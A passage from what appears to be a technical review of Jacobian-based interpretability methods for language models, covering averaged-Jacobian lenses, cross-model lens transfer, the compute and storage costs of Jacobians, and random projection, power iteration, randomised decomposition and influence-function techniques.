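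Ostrow and colleagues reject the account because transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. Yan and colleagues allow for a departure from normality and derive an exact expression for the error it causes, so the disagreement is about how large that error is. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that this error and the error from curvature both shrink towards the final layer, which would fit the noisy readings in early layers.

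Their check of the total error is less convincing because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between slopes, and these have different units. A least-squares prediction also includes a constant term, which the lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma to motivate a related method for words of several tokens, and they note that the output depends on more than the one activation. A fitted slope can therefore include correlations with the rest of the text, while a Jacobian includes only the effect of changing the activation.

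Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to J̄ and found that the squared norm of the Jacobian was concentrated in a small share of them. An average over all pairs therefore mostly reflects this minority. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

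Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens using only the pairs with the largest norms, then counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among its top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, the count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20 per cent, 22.0 with the top 10 per cent and 16.5 with the top 1 per cent. The filter did not help on two-step questions. The results indicate that a norm can be useful for choosing which Jacobians to average, though they come from one model and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

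### Singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian

A lens vector, like any gradient of the form vᵀJ, is a weighted sum of input singular directions, in this case those of J̄. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses these directions without W to split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into a "live" part, along the input directions with the largest singular values, and a "quiet" part. In most of the paper's experiments, the live part covered 1,536 of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

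The first experiment tested whether simple classifiers could recover information such as a text's topic or sentiment from a few coordinates of the activation. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, classifiers did better with the live part than with the whole activation, at both layers tested and for live parts of 768 to 1,792 dimensions. On a broader benchmark of 113 datasets, the two were about equal at layer 12, and the live part was slightly better at layer 20.

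Removing the quiet part, a third of the dimensions chosen for their small average effect, still raised the model's prediction loss. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues compared this increase with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. It was 5 per cent as large at layer 12 and 8 per cent as large at layer 20.

Some of that loss could come from cancellation, since a direction with effects of +3 and −3 in different contexts would average to zero and count as quiet. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues recognise that quiet directions may matter in specific contexts. Choosing the live directions from the averaged JᵀJ instead would show how much cancellation contributes. It would also be useful to compare the results with a projection onto the 1,536 directions with the most variance, which needs no derivatives.

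The main aim of the work was to train better sparse autoencoders, but the projection helped little with this. Most of the improvement over existing autoencoders came from a new design that also worked on unprojected activations. Training on the live part gave a consistent further gain at layer 12 with 80 active latents, but made little difference in the other main comparisons.

### Lenses for other models

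The original experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) built lenses for 23 open language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They asked whether the lens vectors of the same 1,456 words form a similar pattern in different models, so that words with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another. Their similarity score is 1 for proportional patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

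Between families, the score averaged 0.78 in late layers. Comparing only the rows of the unembedding matrices, W, gave 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present there. When Murphy and Brostow randomised the layers of ten models but kept W, the score was 0.57. Training the layers therefore adds to the agreement, but the lens vectors depend substantially on W.

Murphy and Brostow also narrow the problem of arbitrary coordinates. The coordinates of the final latent vector are arbitrary because only W is applied to it. But every layer receives the residual stream through a normalisation step. They show that with RMSNorm, once the learned gains are merged into the next weight matrix, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave the model's function unchanged. These changes preserve the angles between lens vectors, so it makes sense to compare those angles between models.

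To test whether lens vectors have similar causal effects in different models, researchers fitted a rotation from one model's lens vectors to another's and used it to transfer vectors for words left out of the fitting. At mid-depth, a transferred vector's effects on the scores of 2,499 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the receiving model's own lens vector. Vectors made from average activations, without derivatives, transferred about as well between language models, with a correlation of 0.81.

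Derivatives helped more when the receiving model was Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow transferred one object's vector minus another's and added the result to the model's representation of a photograph. When fitted with the same 512 words, lens vectors changed the object the model named in 80 per cent of tests and activation vectors in 41 per cent. These experiments confirm that lens vectors can steer open models, but they do not repeat the comparison between the 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector and the rest.

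### How many texts the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000. With only 10, their lens was better than the logit and tuned lenses at listing intermediate steps, and more texts improved it modestly. Ten texts of 128 tokens contain 82,560 pairs of positions, which may be why so few are enough, although pairs from the same text are not independent. The computation is still considerable, since each text needs one backward pass per output dimension.

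Gurnee and colleagues found that using medians instead of means also made little difference, as did separating effects on the current position from effects on later ones. Holding the attention weights fixed, as Golden does, sometimes increased the effect of removing a lens direction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer could add noise to the lists of words.

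The paper's pseudocode sums over later positions, although its formula averages over them. For texts of 128 tokens, this multiplies every singular value by 64.5, but it doesn't affect the lists of words because the lens normalises J̄h. The absolute size of a singular value of J̄ therefore means little unless you know how the average was scaled.

A stable result shows that there were enough texts to estimate the average, but the individual Jacobians may still differ greatly from it. If a derivative is +3 on half the texts and −3 on the other half, its average reliably approaches zero as the number of texts grows.

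## The cost of Jacobians over vocabularies and corpora

Computing the averaged Jacobian in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes one backward pass per output dimension for every text. The total compute depends on the size of the model, the number of texts and how much of the Jacobian one needs. In Llama-3.2 1B, for example, latent vectors have 2,048 coordinates and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

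### Counting passes for one prompt

A backward pass from one scalar, such as the logit of "table", gives a gradient for every input position. Computing the full Jacobian J of the final latent vector y with respect to every position takes 2,048 passes, one per coordinate of y. The logits are Wy, so their Jacobian is WJ, which takes the same 2,048 passes and a matrix product. Differentiating each logit separately would take 128,256 passes.

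| Quantity | Backward passes | Storage per input position, in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one logit | 1 | 8.2 KB |
| Jacobian of y | 2,048 | 16.8 MB |
| Jacobian of the logits, one logit at a time | 128,256 | 1.05 GB |
| Jacobian of the logits, as WJ | 2,048 | 1.05 GB |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the Jacobians of y take up 16.8 GB and those of the logits 1.05 TB. It is better to store J and W separately and compute rows of WJ as needed.

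Even the singular values of WJ can be computed without forming that large matrix. Any W of this shape factors into QR, where Q has 2,048 perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Multiplying a vector by Q does not change its length, so WJ = QRJ has the same singular values as RJ. Subtracting the average row from W before factoring it removes the shift common to all logits. For a 20-token prompt, finding the singular values of all 20 Jacobians takes less than a trillion arithmetic operations, while the 2,048 backward passes take about 80 trillion.

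These counts assume that we want to know what influenced one prediction. Jacobian-vector products are better for finding what one token influences, because each one gives the effect of a change to that token on every later position. It takes 2,048 of them to cover all directions of one token's embedding. Tracing one prediction back through a 1,000-token prompt this way would take about 2 million products.

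### Running times

On a single graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass of a translation example and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The backward pass is fast partly because it skips the gradients with respect to the weights, which are needed only for training. At this speed, 2,048 separate backward passes would take 55 seconds and 128,256 would take 58 minutes. Integrated Gradients requires more computation than one gradient but less than a full Jacobian. With 20 steps along its path, it requires about 20 times as much computation as the Semantic score.

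Batching output directions can shorten the time needed to compute a full Jacobian. With a short prompt, a processor spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and does little arithmetic with each one. If it handles many directions together, it can fetch the weights once for the whole batch.

Batching uses more memory. For a 128-token text, the gradients of 2,048 directions with respect to the residual stream at one layer take up 2.1 GB, and gradients with respect to the wider vectors inside each layer take up more.

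### Output tokens and input tokens

One Jacobian covers the logits for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, because they are all functions of the same input. But each token that could appear at an input position has its own embedding, so the Jacobian has to be computed again at that point. The Jacobian for "The keys to the cabinet", for example, does not apply to "The cats to the cabinet". A full Jacobian takes 2,048 backward passes, so computing one for every possible token at a single position would take about 263 million.

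A single gradient can still give a rough estimate for every substitution. Let g be the gradient of some score with respect to the current token's embedding x, and let e be the embedding of a replacement. To first order, the score changes by

g·(e − x) = g·e − g·x.

Multiplying the matrix of all input embeddings by the gradient g at one position gives g·e for every token embedding e in the vocabulary. One forward pass, one backward pass and this product are therefore enough to estimate the effects of all 128,255 substitutions at that position. The same backward pass also gives the gradients at the other positions, so repeating the product for each position in a 20-token prompt yields about 2.6 million estimates.

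The estimate omits the curvature of the score. Its error is roughly half of δᵀHδ, where δ = e − x and H is the matrix of second derivatives, so it typically grows with the square of the distance between the embeddings. That distance is seldom small. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.4 times that length apart. The score x² shows what can go wrong when the current token has the embedding 1 and the gradient is therefore 2:

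| Embedding of the replacement | Estimated score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| −3 | −7 | 9 |

The estimate is close for the nearby replacement but far too low for the embedding 3. It ranks −3 last, although −3 ties for the highest score.

Running the model on each changed prompt avoids this error. At 0.069 seconds per forward pass, testing all substitutions at one position would take about two and a half hours, while testing 100 candidates would take 7 seconds. One compromise is to shortlist candidates by the linear estimate and run the model on those. The shortlist will miss tokens like −3, but also running the model on some randomly chosen tokens would show how often that happens.

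Adding the curvature term for one substitution at a time makes little sense, because computing δᵀHδ takes more computation than running the model on the changed prompt. A Jacobian-vector product along δ also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, and it only estimates the change in every logit, while the forward pass gives the exact logits. Derivatives save computation only when one pass covers many substitutions or many input positions.

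### From one prompt to a corpus

Gurnee and colleagues start each backward pass for their lens from one coordinate of the final residual stream at all token positions at once, so backpropagation sums the effects on every later position. Each pass yields one row of every layer's Jacobian, so the number of passes does not depend on the number of layers. At the size of Llama-3.2 1B, a lens over 1,000 texts takes about 2 million passes, and one over 10 texts takes 20,480. Without batching, 2 million passes at 0.027 seconds each would take about 15 hours, although the time per pass varies with the length of the text.

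Summing the effects across a text's 128 target positions before differentiating takes 2,048 passes, while computing a separate Jacobian for each position would take 262,144. A study of what cancels in the average needs the separate Jacobians, so it takes far more passes per text than the lens does.

The lens takes little space to store. For Llama-3.2 1B, the 16 averaged Jacobians, one per layer, take up 268 MB, and W takes up another 1.05 GB. Storing WJ̄ for every layer would take 16.8 GB. Applying the lens to an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual unembedding, which is why Gurnee and colleagues think it needs little enough compute to screen large numbers of transcripts.

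Computing lens vectors for only a few words takes much less work than computing the full averaged Jacobian. Each word's lens vector is an average of gradients and takes one backward pass per text, so ten words over 1,000 texts take 10,000 passes. The full Jacobian is worth computing only for more than 2,048 words, or when the words of interest are not known in advance.

Suppose a full training corpus contains a trillion tokens, divided into contexts of 1,000 tokens, and we want the Jacobian of y at one output position in each context. Each Jacobian takes 2,048 backward passes, so the billion contexts require about 2 trillion. That is 2,048 times as many as one epoch of training, which takes one backward pass per context.

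The difference in arithmetic is smaller, because a backward pass in training also computes gradients for the weights. The forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients each take about the same amount of arithmetic. If that amount is one unit, a training step takes 3 units, while a forward pass and 2,048 backward passes without weight gradients take 2,049, or about 680 times as much. For Llama-3.2 1B, the total is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 130 years on a processor that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second.

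Storage would be a problem even with unlimited computing time. Each context has 1,000 input positions, so the corpus would produce a trillion Jacobians totaling 17 exabytes. A running average takes only 16.8 MB, and one Frobenius norm per Jacobian would take 4 TB. One therefore has to decide before the computation which properties of the Jacobians to keep.

### Random projections

Computing the exact Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J takes one backward pass per output, which Hoffman and colleagues consider impractical for classifiers with as many as 1,000 classes. They therefore estimate the squared norm from gradients in random output directions. For a network with C outputs, they draw C random numbers from a normal distribution and rescale them to form a vector v of length 1. One backward pass gives vᵀJ, and C‖vᵀJ‖² equals the squared norm on average, because the average of vvᵀ is the identity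 matrix divided by C. Averaging over n random vectors shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n.

How large the error is depends on the spectrum. The matrices diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) both have a squared Frobenius norm of 25. A single random direction can give any estimate from 0 to 50 for diag(5, 0), but only from 18 to 32 for diag(3, 4). In general, the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is

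(2/(C + 2)) × [C(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² − 1].

With 2,048 outputs, this gives:

| Non-zero singular values | Typical error of one estimate | Passes for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 200 |
| 100, all equal | 14% | 2 |
| 2,048, all equal | 0% | 1 |

Jacobians with one dominant direction are therefore the hardest case. But even 200 passes are a tenth of what the full Jacobian requires, and the same passes cover every token in the prompt. This would make it practical to add a Frobenius ranking to Liu and colleagues' deletion tests.

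Hoffman and colleagues use the estimate to penalise a large Jacobian norm during training. Many of the random errors cancel across a batch of 100 images, so one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact method. For a small network that recognises digits, training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation. The largest increase they observed was about twofold, for ResNet-18 on colour photographs.

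The projections do not show which input directions matter or how evenly the singular values are spread. For example, with enough projections, the estimates for diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) converge to the same value, because both matrices have a Frobenius norm of 5.

### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of the Jacobian J and its input direction. It starts with a random input direction a, computes Ja with a Jacobian-vector product, and multiplies the result by Jᵀ with a backward pass. It then rescales JᵀJa to length 1 and repeats these steps with the result as the next a.

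Each round multiplies the component of a along the singular vector aᵢ by σᵢ², so the component with the largest singular value gradually dominates. For example, if a starts halfway between the two axes, diag(3, 4) stretches it by a factor of 3.54. One round multiplies its first coordinate by 9 and its second by 16, which raises the stretch to 3.78. After five rounds, the second coordinate is about 18 times as large as the first, and the stretch is 3.997, close to the largest singular value of 4.

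The estimate of σ₁ can never be too high, because the Jacobian stretches no unit vector by more than σ₁. If the two largest singular values are close, the method quickly gives a good estimate of σ₁ but takes many rounds to find the corresponding singular direction. With values of 1 and 0.99, each round increases the ratio of the vector's components along the first and second singular directions by only about 2 per cent.

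Block power iteration follows k directions at once and makes them perpendicular again after each round, which prevents them from all converging on a₁. Ayyub and Strand report that it recovers the top k steering directions in roughly 15 forward passes per pair of source and target layers, few enough for them to examine every pair in a model. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so its 780 pairs would take about 11,700 forward passes. Its latent vectors have 5,120 coordinates, so computing full Jacobians for all these pairs would take about 200,000 backward passes for just one target position.

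Power iteration can lose this advantage when it is used to rank the tokens of a long prompt by spectral norm, because each token has its own Jacobian and needs its own power iteration. Twenty rounds take 40 passes per token. In Llama-3.2 1B, the full Jacobian takes 2,048 backward passes for all positions together, so power iteration takes more passes once the prompt has more than 51 tokens.

### Randomised decomposition

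Randomised decomposition estimates several of the largest singular values without many rounds of iteration. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp describe this family of algorithms in *Finding structure with randomness* (2011). A basic version has four steps:

1. Apply J to k random perpendicular input directions, using k Jacobian-vector products.
2. Find k perpendicular output directions of length 1 that span the results, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
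3. Compute QᵀJ with k backward passes.
4. Compute the singular values of QᵀJ, which has only k rows.

Each random input in step 1 has a component along every singular direction. J amplifies the directions with large singular values, so Q mostly captures the outputs that respond strongly. Step 3 then measures how strongly those outputs depend on all input directions, including those not sampled in step 1.

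Step 3 makes a large difference. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, and k is 10. Typical results for the largest singular value are:

| Method | Passes | Estimate of σ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the products in step 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| All four steps | 20 | 7.1 |
| All four steps, with one round of power iteration before step 2 | 40 | 10.0 |

The projection of a₁ onto the span of ten random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space has only about a tenth of a₁'s length, so the products in step 1 capture little of it. The products also make the spectrum look too flat. Their effective rank is 9.9 out of a possible 10, compared with 3.3 for the Jacobian's ten largest singular values.

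In their work on image encoders, Chung and Kim cite Halko and colleagues' method and describe using Jacobian-vector products in k random perpendicular directions. If they took the singular values directly from those products, their effective ranks describe the encoder's response to a random subspace of the input space rather than the Jacobian's leading singular values. Such ranks can still show differences between encoders, but they would overstate how evenly the sensitivity is spread.

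Like power iteration, randomised decomposition gives little information about the small singular values. It also works poorly if the spectrum falls slowly after the first k values, because Q then mixes the leading output directions with many others. Increasing k or adding a round of power iteration helps but requires more passes.

### Sampling texts

The precision of an average over a random sample of texts depends mainly on the sample size and how much the texts differ. It hardly depends on the size of the corpus, so a thousand texts can estimate an average over a trillion tokens about as well as one over a billion.

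There is then a choice between more texts and more random projections per text. Let B be the variance of the squared Frobenius norm between texts, and P the variance of a single projection estimate within a text. With n texts and m projections for each, the variance of the overall average is

(B + P/m)/n.

Suppose the squared norm averages 100, with a standard deviation of 50 between texts, and a single projection has a standard deviation of 100 within a text. Three ways of spending 1,000 backward passes give these results:

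| Texts | Projections per text | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.1 |

Additional projections reduce only the error within a text, while additional texts reduce both errors. But each new text also needs a forward pass. If forward and backward passes take the same amount of compute, two projections per text would be best in this example.

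Sampling works badly when rare texts dominate the average. Suppose one text in 10,000 has a squared norm of a million and all others have a squared norm of 1. The true average is about 101, but a sample of 1,000 texts has a 90 per cent chance of missing every extreme text and giving an average of 1. Gurnee and colleagues note that the Jacobians of individual positions and texts sometimes have heavy tails, although using medians instead of means changed their lens little. Sampling separately from code, poetry, contracts and other kinds of text reduces the risk of missing extreme texts if they belong to a known category. An average over a sample cannot identify the most sensitive text in a corpus.

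### Tracing latents back to training data

So far, the weights have stayed fixed. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan) studies how a training example affected a prediction by changing the weights, and which latents were responsible. It uses influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let G be the gradient of the loss on a training example with respect to the weights, and let q be the same gradient for a test example. H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. Giving the training example slightly more weight changes the test loss at the rate

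−qᵀH⁻¹G = −uᵀG, with u = H⁻¹q.

Yu and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder at an intermediate layer and consider only the weights after it. G then depends on the autoencoder's latents r₁, r₂, …, and they define the contribution of latent j as

−rⱼ uᵀ(∂G/∂rⱼ).

A direct calculation takes one Jacobian-vector product per latent. Each product is a vector with one entry for every weight after the autoencoder, which may be hundreds of millions of entries. Taking the dot product with u then reduces this vector to one number.

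Changing the order avoids this. Since u is the same for all latents, one can first form the scalar uᵀG and then take its gradient with respect to all the latents in a single reverse pass. The result is the same because, by Clairaut's theorem, the order of differentiation with respect to weights and latents does not matter, provided the second derivatives are continuous.

For example, let the loss be θ₁r₁² + θ₂r₁r₂, with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and latents r₁ and r₂. Its gradient with respect to the weights is G = (r₁², r₁r₂). If u = (3, 1), then uᵀG = 3r₁² + r₁r₂, whose gradient with respect to the latents is (6r₁ + r₂, r₁). At r = (1, 2), this gradient is (8, 1). Multiplying each entry by the value of its latent and changing the sign gives the latents' contributions to the change in test loss, −8 and −2. The direct method gives the same result by first computing ∂G/∂r₁ = (2, 2) and ∂G/∂r₂ = (0,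 1), then taking the dot product of each with u.

Yu and colleagues report that the reordering makes the calculation 10 to 20 times faster in practice. This speedup is much smaller than the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder, which is often in the thousands. The direct method can skip inactive latents, because they have rⱼ = 0 and contribute nothing. A pass through second derivatives also takes more compute than an ordinary backward pass.

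The method still has to repeat the calculation for every training example, and u is different for each test example. Searching the trillion-token corpus for the sources of one prediction would take at least a billion passes, about as many as an epoch of training. For a model with a billion weights, H is far too large to invert exactly, so Yu and colleagues approximate its inverse. They also evaluate ∂G/∂rⱼ only at the actual latents instead of averaging it along a path from zero, which takes less computation but can miss a latent whose effect has saturated.
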